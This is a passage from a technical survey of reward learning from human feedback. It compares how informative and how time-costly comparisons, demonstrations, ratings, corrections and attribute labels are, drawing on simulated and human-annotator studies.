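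β also changes which kind of feedback is best. One might expect demonstrations to be more informative than comparisons whenever people are equally reliable at both, since a demonstrator chooses from so many more options. In the simulations this held only at high values of β, and at low values comparisons provided more information.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the crossover with an invented example. A person cares about one of several features and either likes or dislikes it. Each feature has two extreme options, one showing a lot of it and the other showing the opposite, and a larger number of cautious options that show a little. Someone giving a demonstration picks from all the options for all the features, whereas in a comparison the program offers only the two extreme options for one feature.

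The effect is easy to calculate for two features with ten cautious options each. Suppose a matching extreme option is worth 3, a matching cautious option is worth 2, and any option for the other feature is worth 1. An extreme option in the wrong direction is worth −3, and a cautious one is worth −2.

| β | Gain from a comparison | Gain from a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 bits | 0.06 bits |
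| 2 | 0.50 bits | 1.42 bits |

At β = 0.2 the demonstrator chooses almost at random and usually lands on one of the many cautious options, which reveal little. The comparison removes those options. At β = 2 the demonstrator usually chooses an option for the right feature, whereas the comparison yields at most half a bit, because the program has to pick a feature to ask about without knowing which is right, and it picks the wrong one half the time. If there were only one feature, comparisons would reveal more than demonstrations at every β.

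Ghosal and colleagues did not test keypoint labels, but the same argument probably applies to them, because a keypoint label also involves a choice from a very large set. An attentive annotator could convey a lot by placing four marks, but a tired one would place them haphazardly, in one of millions of possible combinations, and might convey more by answering a simple question about two clips.

People usually aren't equally reliable at every kind of feedback. In one simulation, Ghosal and colleagues made comparisons very reliable (β = 10) and demonstrations very unreliable (β = 0.1). A program that assumed β = 1 for both undervalued comparisons, and it performed worse mainly because it asked for the wrong kind of feedback. In another simulation, demonstrations were the most reliable kind, but the program overestimated the reliability of every kind, and it performed worse mainly because of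 how it interpreted the answers. Starting with demonstrations and finishing with comparisons is therefore not always a good plan.

The human data come from seven people aged 21 to 58, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by using controls that slipped. People made close to the best choices in the comparisons, so estimating β made little difference there. Estimating β did improve learning from demonstrations, and it helped particularly when the program could choose between the two kinds of feedback. The study shows that differences in reliability matter, but it can't show how large they normally are, because the researchers built the difference into the interface. They left the time and mental effort of each kind of feedback to future work.

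β is hard to measure because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so doubling every score and halving β gives the same probabilities. If all the labels are of one kind, a reward model whose scale is free to vary will absorb β. Combining several kinds requires knowing how reliable they are relative to each other. Ghosal and colleagues fixed the scale of the reward and estimated β in a calibration stage, where they told people which reward to pursue and observed how well they did it. This is easy with coloured tiles, but it would be harder to give someone a formula for natural walking and ask them to judge clips by it.

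People also make systematic mistakes, which β describes only roughly. In simulations, estimating β helped when people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about how their actions would turn out. Such optimism affects demonstrations more than comparisons. Someone who underestimates how slippery the floor is may demonstrate a bad route, yet still judge two finished clips correctly, because the clips show what happened on each route.

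### What comparisons can't settle

Asking more questions reduces the effect of labelling mistakes, but some ambiguity remains no matter how many comparisons are collected. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a kind of feedback as a function from rewards to data. If two rewards would produce the same data, no amount of that data can distinguish them, and the true reward is only partially identifiable. Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. An agent can train on either reward if both lead to the same best policy.

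Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all rewards doesn't change which of two clips is better or which policy is best. Potential-based shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged, and comparing complete runs that start from equal potentials can't reveal it because the terms it adds cancel.

A more serious ambiguity is that error-free comparisons show only the order of the clips, while an agent that faces risk also needs to know how much better one clip is than another. For example, if everyone ranks a fast walk above a slow walk and a slow walk above a fall, that ranking doesn't determine whether a policy that always walks slowly is better than one that walks fast nine times out of ten and falls once.

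| Score for fast, slow, fall | Fast policy, on average | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 0 | 9 | 8 |
| 10, 9.5, 0 | 9 | 9.5 |

The order of the clips is the same in both rows, but the best policy differs. An annotator could identify the better policy by judging both over many runs, which takes far longer than comparing two clips.

The Bradley-Terry model infers distances from the annotators' inconsistency. If people prefer one clip 73% of the time, the model infers a gap of 1, and if they always prefer it, the best-fitting gap is infinite. The distances are therefore correct only if errors become rarer as the gap grows, in the way the formula assumes. If an annotator looked away at random during clips of falls, the extra errors would make falling seem less bad than it is.

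Economists have a similar difficulty when they infer preferences from choices. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) shows that an estimate from a large but finite set of pairwise choices may not be close to a person's true preferences, even when an infinite sequence would determine them exactly. The paper gives conditions on the alternatives, the preferences and the sequence of pairs under which finite data is enough to get close. Even then, it finds that recovering a utility function, which scores the alternatives as a reward model must, is harder than recovering their order.

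Skalse and colleagues prove that if a data source is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is anything computed from it alone. By the same reasoning, the artificial preferences in the attribute method can't reveal more about what the user wants than the original labels and the chosen targets do, however many a program generates. They may still make training easier.

### Annotators who want different things

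Most data sets combine answers from several people, usually without a record of what each person had in mind. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such missing influences hidden context. Differences in hidden context can systematically change the objective a program learns from the comparisons.

For example, suppose 60% of annotators rank three clips in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Most annotators prefer A to B, but B wins 70% of its comparisons overall and A wins only 60%. When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks clips by their total wins, so the reward model puts B first. Without clip C in the data, it would put A first. The learned objective therefore depends on which clips the researchers include, even if no one makes a mistake.

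*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines what a program can learn about why annotators disagree. If annotators must pick a winner and the data doesn't record who answered, an even split between A and B has at least three possible explanations. Everyone may be choosing erratically, half may firmly prefer A and half B, or nobody may have a preference. In all three cases, two different annotators disagree half the time.

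| What lies behind an even split | Same person contradicts himself or herself | Chooses "no preference" when allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic choices | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 100% |

The two columns together separate the three cases, but neither does alone. Saravanan and colleagues prove in general that asking the same person twice reveals how much of the disagreement is lasting, and that allowing people to abstain reveals how many have no clear choice. Forced, anonymous answers reveal only which clip people prefer on average.

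The explanation affects what the designers should do next. They can collect more labels to average out erratic choices. But averaging the preferences of two groups that firmly disagree may produce an agent that neither group likes, so a separate policy for each might be better. If nobody has a preference, the designers should ask about a different pair or improve the question.

Repeating questions takes time, however. In their tests on artificial data, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 forced answers per question and up to 64 of each richer type. A project that shows each pair of clips to one or two annotators can't estimate this for individual pairs, although it might estimate an average over many. An abstention is also ambiguous, because it can mean a tie, a refusal or two clips the annotator can't compare. The "equal" button in *Uni-RLHF* has the same problem.

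Attribute questions should avoid some of this disagreement, at least for properties like speed. But the two camps can still disagree about which gait looks more human, and then the strength estimator has the same problem the reward model would have had.

### Do comparisons leave the least ambiguity?

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (July 2026) proved that, with unlimited, error-free answers, comparisons leave a smaller set of possible rewards than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do. Their rewards are weighted sums of known features, as in the example with speed and height, so each answer rules out the weights that contradict it.

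A demonstration shows that one run is at least as good as every other run from the same starting state. A correction shows that the corrected run is better than the original from the same start. An emergency stop shows that halting is better than carrying on. These are all comparisons between particular pairs of runs, so a person who can compare *any* two runs can give all of this information and more, such as the order of two bad runs, which no demonstration reveals.

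The result depends heavily on comparisons being allowed between "any two runs", including runs from different starting states. The proof that comparisons reveal more than corrections requires at least two starting states, and at least one pair of runs from different starts whose order can't be inferred from pairs with the same start. If a robot always begins in the same pose and annotators compare complete runs, unlimited corrections reveal just as much as comparisons. The same is often true of language model training, where the prompt is the starting state and annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt.

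Christiano and colleagues' robot clips begin at different points in a run, so their annotators can compare across starts. But the annotators have to answer as the theory assumes. Suppose one clip shows an ant close to its target and barely moving, and another shows an ant far away but making good progress. Under a reward for being near the target, the first clip has the higher total. A person asked which *behaviour* is better may well choose the second, to allow for its worse start. A program that doesn't account for this would draw the wrong conclusion from pairs with different starts, which are the pairs that give comparisons their advantage.

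The proof for demonstrations instead requires two suboptimal runs whose order the demonstrations don't determine. Such pairs are common. But an agent may never need to know which of two failures is worse if it only has to find the best run in the same environment, from starts that the demonstrations covered. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, its task tolerates that ambiguity. Knowing which failure is worse becomes useful when the environment changes and the demonstrated route is no longer available.

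A new environment can also expose ambiguity that no feedback in the old one could have removed. If every route through a building crosses the same number of wet tiles, no kind of label collected there can teach the robot how bad wet tiles are. Larian and colleagues proved a general version of this. They also sampled 200 six-cell layouts and worked out what all the optimal demonstrations in each would reveal about the reward. The range of rewards consistent with those demonstrations was narrow in some layouts and wide in others.

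With a limited number of questions, the ranking of comparisons and demonstrations reverses. In a grid world with two features, Larian and colleagues drew random questions and measured the share of possible rewards that remained. Demonstrations left the smallest share at every budget from 1 to 20 questions. Comparisons came close only from about 15 questions and never overtook demonstrations, although Larian and colleagues write that they do as the budget grows. Corrections and stops stayed well behind. Every label counted as one question, so a demonstration would count the same as a comparison even if it took ten times as long.

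How the program picks its questions can matter more than the kind of feedback. In a second set of grid worlds, where the robot had to avoid lava, emergency stops worked better than comparisons when the program chose questions at random. Random pairs of runs seldom differed in whether the robot touched the lava, so most comparisons were about less important things, while the stops clustered just before the robot entered the lava. When an algorithm selected the layouts and questions, comparisons led to perfect behaviour across the 50 lava layouts that Larian and colleagues mapped, but stops did not.

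These results don't cover attribute or keypoint labels. A keypoint resembles an emergency stop in that the person points to a particular moment, without waiting for a pair of clips that happens to isolate it. But stopping the robot also shows that what comes next is bad, while marking the same frame doesn't show whether it is.

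## Experiments with simulated annotators

A simulated annotator is a program that computes labels from a known reward or from a measured property of behaviour, such as walking speed. It can produce thousands of labels without human labour, so researchers can try several kinds of feedback on the same task. They know exactly how many labels they used for each kind, but not how long people would have taken to give them.

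### Attribute feedback against comparisons

Guan and colleagues tested attribute feedback against comparative feedback on four simulated tasks. A two-legged robot walked with adjustable step size and softness, and a car changed lanes more or less sharply and at different distances from the car behind. A robot arm lifted objects at different speeds and with more or less wobble. In the last task, a snake moved by folding and stretching its body, and the attributes were the width of its bends, its compression and its speed.

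Each task had 20 sampled target behaviours, none of which appeared in the recorded data. The simulated user gave feedback either by asking for more or less of an attribute or by comparing pairs of clips. A trial succeeded if the agent's measured attributes came within a set tolerance of the target using at most 500 labels. The tolerance divided each attribute's range into roughly five to ten bands.

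The comparison method was a stronger version of the one Christiano and colleagues used. Normally an agent must retrain each time the reward model changes, and retraining can fail even when the reward model is good. Guan and colleagues removed that risk by generating a large pool of runs in advance and having the agent show whichever run the current reward model scored highest. They also tried several ways of choosing the clips to compare and reported the best results.

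| Task | Attribute feedback: targets reached | Average responses | Comparisons: targets reached | Average labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 20 of 20 | 3.75 | 20 of 20 | 84.6 |
| Lane change | 19 of 20 | 3.95 | 20 of 20 | 162.3 |
| Robot arm | 20 of 20 | 2.8 | 12 of 20 | 159.5 |
| Snake | 17 of 20 | 4.17 | 1 of 20 | not given |

These results are for the method with a target attribute vector. The averages cover only successful trials, so they understate how many labels the comparison method needs on the robot arm. Counting each of its eight failures there as 500 labels would raise its average from 159.5 to about 296. But on the lane-change task, comparisons were slightly more reliable, since they reached the one target that attribute feedback missed.

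The method based on small edits did worse. It reached 19 of the walker targets but only 11 of the snake targets. On the robot arm, it needed about 12 responses, compared with three for the target method.

Guan and colleagues then made the bands five to ten times narrower. On the walker, attribute feedback reached 14 targets after 7.29 responses on average, and comparisons reached 7 targets after 288. A binary search should need two or three extra answers per attribute to be that much more precise, so the rise from 3.75 to 7.29 responses is about what one would expect.

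Comparisons took so many labels because the comparison method also had to learn from them what a soft step looks like, which the attribute method had already learned from the builders' labels. Picking a combination of attribute bands takes much less information. In the original test, two attributes with five to ten bands each give 25 to 100 combinations, so picking one takes at most 6.6 bits, and 85 comparisons can carry far more than that.

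The test therefore compares two whole systems, which differ in more than the kind of answer the user gives. To isolate the effect of the answer type, one could also give the comparison method the trained strength estimator, so that its labels only had to locate a target among two known attributes. Guan and colleagues considered starting the comparison method from previously trained reward models, which would partly fix this.

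The simulated user also had an easier job than a person would. On the walker, the program measured softness by how fast the feet moved and landed. The same measure shaped the recorded clips, determined the user's answers and decided whether a trial had succeeded, so "soft" meant the same thing at all three stages. A real user might care more about noise or how much the robot's body bounces.

Even with perfect answers, both attribute methods had trouble near the extremes. In one failed walker trial, the user wanted longer steps and the search raised the target strength from 18.51 to 18.62, but the robot's steps did not get longer. The search got stuck because it relies on the behaviour changing whenever the target does. In a trial of the small-edits method, the robot was already taking very long steps when the user asked for more softness, and the robot repeated the same walk. Wanting a robot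 to move as quietly as possible is a request for this sort of extreme.

### When do the builders' labels pay off?

The 3.75 responses do not include the work that the builders did beforehand. According to Guan and colleagues, learning two attributes takes about 200 labelled clips "and the orderings among them". A program could supply those orderings in the simulation, but in practice people would have to produce them, and the amount of work would depend on their method.

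Labelling would take the fewest judgements, 200, if each clip needed only one, for instance if an annotator could place it on a scale for both attributes at once. Each walker user then needs 84.6 − 3.75 = 80.85 fewer judgements than with the comparison method. Since 200 / 80.85 is about 2.5, the attribute method needs fewer judgements overall from the third user onward.

Sorting all the clips through comparisons requires much more feedback. The 200 clips have 200! possible orders, and a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number that remain. Sorting them therefore takes at least log₂(200!) ≈ 1,245 comparisons for one attribute, or about 2,490 for both. Dividing 2,490 by 80.85 gives 30.8, so the break-even point moves to the 31st user.

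| Users | Comparisons only | Attributes, 200 judgements to set up | Attributes, 2,490 judgements to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 204 | 2,494 |
| 3 | 254 | 211 | 2,501 |
| 31 | 2,623 | 316 | 2,606 |
| 100 | 8,460 | 575 | 2,865 |

This calculation assumes that every judgement takes the same time, that nobody makes mistakes, and that the averages from 20 targets hold for real users. It also assumes that all users want something these two attributes can express, and it leaves out the work of recording the clips and choosing the attributes. A third attribute would add at least another 1,245 comparisons if people had to sort the clips on it too.

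The true annotation effort probably lies between the two cases, because the strength estimator can train on a set of ranked pairs and doesn't need the complete order. The minimum number of pairs it needs is unclear. The figure of 200 clips is also uncertain, because it comes from testing how well the estimator ordered new pairs of clips, which is easier than getting an agent to reach a target.

At four seconds per judgement, the longer set-up would take about 2.8 hours, and each user would then spend 15 seconds instead of nearly six minutes. A company might accept a late break-even for that reason alone, since its own staff would do the set-up and its customers would save time. The break-even also comes sooner if users want more precision. It falls to the ninth user with the averages from the stricter walker test, although those averages leave out the many comparison trials that failed.

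Guan and colleagues tested whether the builders could skip the labelling by using a method that looks for attributes in unlabelled recordings. The method grouped clips that looked alike, but it missed subtle differences and didn't put the clips in any meaningful order.

### Six kinds of feedback with 10,000 labels each

In the largest of these experiments, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*) tested six kinds of feedback in ten environments: six simulated bodies that walk, hop or swim, one robot arm task and three driving tasks. For each kind, they generated 10,000 labels, trained a reward model on them and then used it to train agents.

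All the labels came from the true reward or from expert policies trained on it. Ratings ran from 1 to 10, based on the total reward of a 50-step segment. Comparisons favoured the segment with more reward and excluded pairs with nearly equal rewards. An expert policy supplied the demonstrations and also the corrections, which started from the same state as a weaker segment and earned more reward.

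The other two kinds were descriptions and descriptive preferences. To make them, the program pooled the about 500,000 individual steps of all the segments and sorted them into 10,000 clusters of similar states and actions. A description consists of a cluster's average state, action and true reward. A descriptive preference indicates which of two clusters has the higher reward.

The two descriptive kinds generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations did better for the swimmer, for example. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons in many of the environments, and Metz and colleagues conclude that the results challenge the assumption that comparisons are superior.

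Each description here states how much reward a certain kind of moment earns, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn. Training on 10,000 descriptions therefore amounts to showing the model 10,000 worked examples, whereas a comparison between two 50-step segments gives far less information. This result shouldn't be counted in favor of attribute feedback, because attribute labels don't state what the user wants.

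A person would find it very hard to give these descriptions. They would have to look at an average posture with average forces at every joint, possibly one the robot never adopts, and put an accurate number on it. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions in the real world would be challenging.

Matching by count also doesn't account for the time each label takes. At four seconds each, 10,000 comparisons take about 11 hours. If a description took 40 seconds, 11 hours would yield only 1,000. When Metz and colleagues reduced the number of labels, comparisons held up relatively well, while descriptions and ratings did noticeably worse. Comparisons might therefore do better for the same amount of human time. This test isn't conclusive, though, because it sampled from the 10,000 narrow clusters, whereas someone planning to collect 1,000 descriptions would have made 1,000 broader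 clusters.

Descriptions were also the most robust to errors. Metz and colleagues added random noise to the rewards or ratings used to generate the labels, and to the recorded states and actions in demonstrations. In the environment they examined most closely, a running cheetah-like robot, comparisons and ratings lost more accuracy than descriptions did. This may be partly because random errors in thousands of numbers tend to cancel out when a model is fitted to all of them. The test added a comparable amount of noise to every kind of feedback, but a person would surely make larger errors when assigning a reward to an average posture than when choosing the better of two clips. For comparisons, the noise mostly flipped labels between similar segments, which Metz and colleagues note may underestimate human errors such as misclicks.

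The experiment also distinguishes information from usefulness. How closely a reward model agreed with the true reward was only weakly related to how well the resulting agent performed. For a simulated humanoid, reward models that correlated poorly with the true reward still produced agents close to expert level, especially those trained on demonstrations. For a four-legged "ant", the correlation was high but the agents were mediocre.

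### Do different kinds of feedback complement each other?

Metz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of their six reward models. The average did as well as the best single feedback type for the cheetah, but no better than a typical one for a two-legged walker. In earlier trials on the cheetah, every pair of feedback types without corrections did better than either type alone, so adding a poor source can cancel the benefit of combining.

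A weakness of averaging is that separately trained models can put their rewards on different scales. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a single reward model on all the labels together. Each kind of feedback has its own formula for the probability of a label under a given reward, such as the Bradley-Terry model for comparisons, and training looks for one reward that makes all the labels probable. The model also estimates the uncertainty of the reward in each state.

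The experiments used comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. On a ten-by-ten grid with traps, demonstrations made the model confident about rewards along the expert's path but left most of the grid undetermined. Comparisons gave information about more of the grid, but sometimes led the model to assign high rewards to squares that the agent merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal but revealed little about the squares around it, and stops identified the places to avoid. A model trained on all four kinds of feedback came close to the true reward.

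In the main experiment, Baur and colleagues gave each kind of feedback a fixed number of labels, and a combination received all the labels for each kind it included. On the grids this meant 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, one demonstration and 256 stops, so the full combination had 385 labels while comparisons alone had 64. They also ran a test that limited every combination to 64 labels in total. The scores below run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for a policy trained on the true reward.

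| Grid | Comparisons alone (64) | All four (385) | Comparisons alone, second test (64) | All four (64) | Best result with 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 59.2 | 100.0 | 59.0 | 61.9 | 99.1, demonstrations and ratings |
| Sparse reward | 80.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 52.9 | 88.2, demonstrations and ratings |
| Trap | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 | 75.5, comparisons and ratings |

When the total number of labels is equal, most of the advantage of using all four kinds of feedback disappears on these grids, and on the trap grid comparisons alone are clearly better. Baur and colleagues write that the gains "persist" under matched budgets. That description fits their other three tasks better, but two of those were so easy that nearly every choice of feedback scored close to 100. On the third, landing a spacecraft, all four kinds together scored 112.4 with 256 labels in total, well above the 47.5 for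 comparisons alone but slightly below the 115.7 for demonstrations alone.

Small differences in the table mean little. The two columns for comparisons alone differ by ten points on the sparse grid, though both used 64 labels. Ratings alone, also with 64 labels in each test, scored 41.1 in one and 61.6 in the other on the cliff grid. The two tests used different settings for training the models, and their results also varied by chance.

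Choosing a good pair of feedback types seems to matter more than using every type. Demonstrations and ratings work well together on the cliff grid, plausibly because demonstrations show a safe route and ratings show how good the rest of the grid is. If labels are limited, using some of them for stops leaves fewer for more informative types.

Combining kinds of feedback protected against misjudging an annotator's reliability, the problem Ghosal and colleagues studied. Baur and colleagues made the comparisons almost random while the program still treated the annotator as reliable. On the cliff grid, the score with all four kinds of feedback fell only from 100 to 90.3. Corrupting the ratings or stops did no harm there. But when they corrupted the demonstration, the score fell to 38.1, even though the other 384 labels were fine. The program treated the demonstrator as almost never wrong, so it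 weighted that one label heavily.

### Ratings against comparisons

A rating can carry more than one bit, so we might expect one rating to be more useful than one comparison. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) found some support for this. Its method, R4, repeatedly draws one clip from each rating class and ranks the clips by the reward model's scores. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating.

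For example, suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67, and training changes the scores until the first clip scores higher than the third. The actual method uses smoothed ranks instead of whole numbers, because training needs a loss that changes gradually.

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 against three comparison methods and an older rating method on six simulated robot tasks, with labels computed from the true reward. They ran each method five times per task. Agents trained with R4 learned significantly faster than agents trained with any of the other four methods on three tasks, and reached significantly higher final rewards on four tasks.

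Every method received the same number of labels. Since a comparison covers two clips, a human annotator would have to watch twice as many clips for the comparison methods. Ratings gave better results, and they would also take less time if annotators spend most of their time watching clips. That time saving could disappear if choosing a rating takes much longer than picking the better of two clips.

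Another advantage of perfectly consistent ratings is that they imply the answers to many comparisons. If an annotator spreads 100 ratings evenly over five classes, every clip in a higher class beats every clip in a lower one, so the ratings imply the answers to 4,000 comparisons, whereas 100 comparisons give only 100 answers directly. But this works only if a "3" means the same at the end of the session as at the beginning. The simulated annotator's standards never drift by accident. R4 does change its rating classes during training, splitting poor behaviour finely at first and merging those classes as the agent improves, but the program makes these changes according to the true reward.

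Results also depend on how a method uses its labels. The older rating method pulls the scores of all clips in a class towards the same midpoint, although some clips are better than others. In a separate test with fixed sets of ratings, R4 learned faster or reached higher final rewards than this method on all three tasks. Both methods used the same labels, so only the loss could explain the difference. When studies disagree about whether ratings beat comparisons, the cause may be the training method.

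R4 also used its own method to select clips for labeling and collected more labels early in training. These differences probably don't explain the whole result, because R4 did about as well without them on two of the three tasks where Kharyal and colleagues removed them. The comparison methods did worse when they used R4's schedule.

Eight people then rated clips of one or both of two robot tasks, giving 100 ratings per task. They could choose how many classes to use, and they used between 4 and 12. Some put only one clip in a class, and people often gave different ratings to clips with almost the same true reward. The simulated ratings for fixed data sets had been evenly balanced across classes, which makes each rating as informative as possible. R4 nevertheless did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones, and it beat the older rating method on both tasks.

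The participants reported a low workload, 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they made no comparisons, so the study can't show whether rating was easier than comparing.

### From label counts to human time

Simulations can show how slow a kind of feedback could be before it lost its advantage, though they can't measure how long a label takes. On Guan and colleagues' walker task, a user needed about 22 comparisons for every attribute response. A response could take up to about 22 times as long as a comparison and still save the user time, leaving aside the builders' work. On Baur and colleagues' cliff grid, one demonstration led to a score of 80.4, while 64 comparisons led to 59.2. At four seconds per comparison, the demonstration would be the better choice even if it took four minutes. On the trap grid, one demonstration led to 46.5 and the comparisons to 78.3, so the demonstration would be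 worse however quickly someone gave it.

Timed experiments are needed to test whether people stay within such limits. Simulations also leave out preparation, because a program needs no instructions, worked examples or practice. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of research from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms for learning from preferences had been tested on people other than their authors.

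Keypoint labels are especially hard to simulate because a known reward doesn't determine which moments a person would mark. None of these four studies includes keypoints.

Simulated users also know from the start what they want. A real user who asks for a quieter robot may find, after a few clips, that the softest walk is too slow to be useful. By then a binary search has discarded the part of the range the user now prefers, so it has to start again. A reward model trained on comparisons keeps the outdated answers in its data, but new answers can gradually outweigh them.

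## Comparisons from people: labelling effort, errors and trained agents

Metz and colleagues note that comparisons are popular partly because researchers assume people find them easier than giving scores. But Yuan and colleagues write that ratings can be less demanding, although crowdsourcing tends to favour relative comparisons. The obvious test is to time the same people doing both.

### Half an hour of ratings, half an hour of comparisons

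*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested ratings against comparisons with 20 people who had never seen the tasks before. Seven trained a running cheetah-like robot, seven trained a swimmer, and six tried to teach a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order, with a ten-minute break between the two. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and there were only two rating classes, such as "good" and "bad".

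| | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per minute | 14.0 | 8.7 |
| Seconds per label | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Labels in 30 minutes | 421 | 261 |
| Clips judged per minute | 14.0 | 17.4 |

A comparison took about 60% longer than a rating. For the cheetah it took more than twice as long, which White and colleagues attribute mainly to many of the pairs looking very similar. Overall, though, people got through more clips per minute when comparing, so the time saved by rating seems to come from watching one clip instead of two, not from an easier judgement. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık reports a similar saving for spoken or written corrections such as "cut the pieces larger". Learning from them was almost twice as fast in elapsed time as learning from comparisons, because the user watched only one behaviour.

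In questionnaires after each session, the participants also said that comparing took more effort than rating, was more demanding and difficult, and left them more insecure and discouraged. They felt they had done the task better with ratings. But they were evenly divided on which method they liked more, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

Unlike most others, this study also trained agents on the same task with the same amount of human time. On the cheetah, ratings and comparisons led to similar average rewards, and on the swimmer, ratings did better. When one of the researchers gave the labels, ratings did better on both tasks, but that was a single run of each. The backflip had no reward to measure, but both methods taught the hopper to flip, and White and colleagues judged the best flip learned from ratings to be closer to what they had in mind.

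The evidence for better agents is weaker than the evidence for faster labelling. One of the seven cheetah runs with ratings failed badly, ending with a negative reward, while the other runs usually ended above 20. White and colleagues suspect that some participants misunderstood the task, and they also plot results for only the three best participants, for whom ratings do clearly better on both tasks. But real annotators can also misunderstand a task, so the results for all seven are the better guide to what a project should expect.

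The speed advantage of ratings also depends on how they are distributed. A two-class rating carries a full bit only if both classes are equally common. If an annotator calls 90% of the clips bad, which could easily happen early in training, each rating carries at most 0.47 bits, or 6.6 bits a minute at the measured speed. Error-free comparisons could still carry up to 8.7 bits a minute, since two bad clips usually differ in how bad they are. The advantage of ratings disappears once about 85% of the clips fall into one class. White and colleagues list class imbalance as a limitation of their method.

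In a separate test, one of the researchers rated cheetah clips using between two and eight classes, and the agents did better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. The timed study used only two, which was probably a poor setting for learning from ratings. It may also have made rating look faster than it would be with more classes, because choosing between "good" and "bad" is quicker than choosing among five grades.

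People differ in how strict they are, and the training method allows for this by setting the boundaries between classes so that the reward model puts as many clips in each class as the annotator did. If someone calls 30 out of 100 clips good, the 30 with the highest predicted scores count as good. A more generous annotator gets a lower boundary. This doesn't help if an annotator becomes stricter halfway through, which White and colleagues consider a risk as people tire.

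The seconds per label don't transfer reliably to other projects. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to compare clips of the same length, against 6.9 seconds here. That difference between two groups doing the same kind of labelling is about as large as the difference between rating and comparing.

### Asking the same question twice

A fast label is less useful if the annotator would answer differently the next time. Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, measured annotators' consistency by repeating questions within a labelling session. The clips showed a robot arm picking up a can and putting it in a bin. The arm succeeded in every clip, so annotators had to judge how well it had done the task.

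The researchers first watched 12 people label 36 pairs each, then interviewed them. All of them put either safety or efficiency first, but many had trouble settling on criteria. One participant decided that knocking a can over was a serious fault, then saw the robot pick up a fallen can and changed his mind. Another missed a small collision between the can and the table. Several found the work boring, and one called it "incredibly tedious".

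Some of these problems affect a reward model more than others. If someone changes criteria after ten pairs, the first ten labels reflect an objective they no longer hold. Someone who never notices collisions gives consistent labels, and the reward model learns that collisions don't matter.

Lyu and colleagues then built a labelling tool to reduce these errors. It marks moments such as collisions so that annotators can replay them, and it shows how unusual a clip is in features like path length. It presents very different pairs first, so that people see the range of behaviour before they make fine distinctions. After each repeated question, it either praises the annotator for consistency or suggests a break. Half of the 42 new participants used this tool, and the other half used a plain interface with two videos side by side. Each participant labelled 105 different pairs and 10 repeats.

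| | Plain interface | Assisted interface |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
| Seconds per pair | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own labels (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |

The differences in consistency and time were statistically significant, but those in effort and confidence were not. With the plain interface, people changed their answer on about one in five repeated pairs, yet they were fairly confident in their labels. Repeating some of the questions is therefore a better check on the labels than asking annotators how sure they are.

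The assisted interface takes longer per pair but provides almost the same amount of information per minute as the plain one, if we ignore ties and assume that each answer departs from the person's settled preference with a fixed probability e, independently of the others. Two answers to the same pair then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so a consistency of 79% corresponds to an error rate of about 12%, and 89% to about 6%. At those error rates, an answer from the plain interface carries 0.47 bits and one from the assisted interface 0.68 bits. At 5.1 and 3.7 pairs a minute, the interfaces provide 2.4 and 2.5 bits a minute.

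On this rough calculation, a project that only needed to average out random errors could collect more labels with the plain interface. The assisted interface is easier to justify when errors are systematic, because extra labels from people who all overlook the same collision won't correct the mistake. The repeat test can't measure this benefit, since someone who misses the collision twice counts as consistent.

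The order of the pairs may also explain part of the gain in consistency. Each repeat was drawn at random from the pairs labelled so far, so about a third of the repeats should come from the first 15 pairs. With the assisted interface, those 15 were the most distinct pairs, which are easier to judge the same way twice.

Changing how many clips each answer covers can also make better use of an annotator's time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) let expert users compare whole groups of behaviours and search for useful comparisons in an overview of the recordings. Each user worked for 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes with ordinary pairs. The resulting policies earned an average reward of 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, and groups led to the better policy in seven of ten sessions. If the two interfaces were equally good,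 the group interface would win at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time, so the result is promising but uncertain. It suggests that limited annotator time constrains pairwise comparisons more than comparisons in general.

### Ordered rules for crowd workers

Lyu's participants had to work out for themselves what made one clip better. When Yuan and colleagues collected comparisons for *Uni-RLHF*, they removed most of that work by giving annotators written rules for every task, most of them in order of priority. The annotators were about 100 paid crowd workers aged 18 to 45, from many professions and with no experience in robotics or reinforcement learning.

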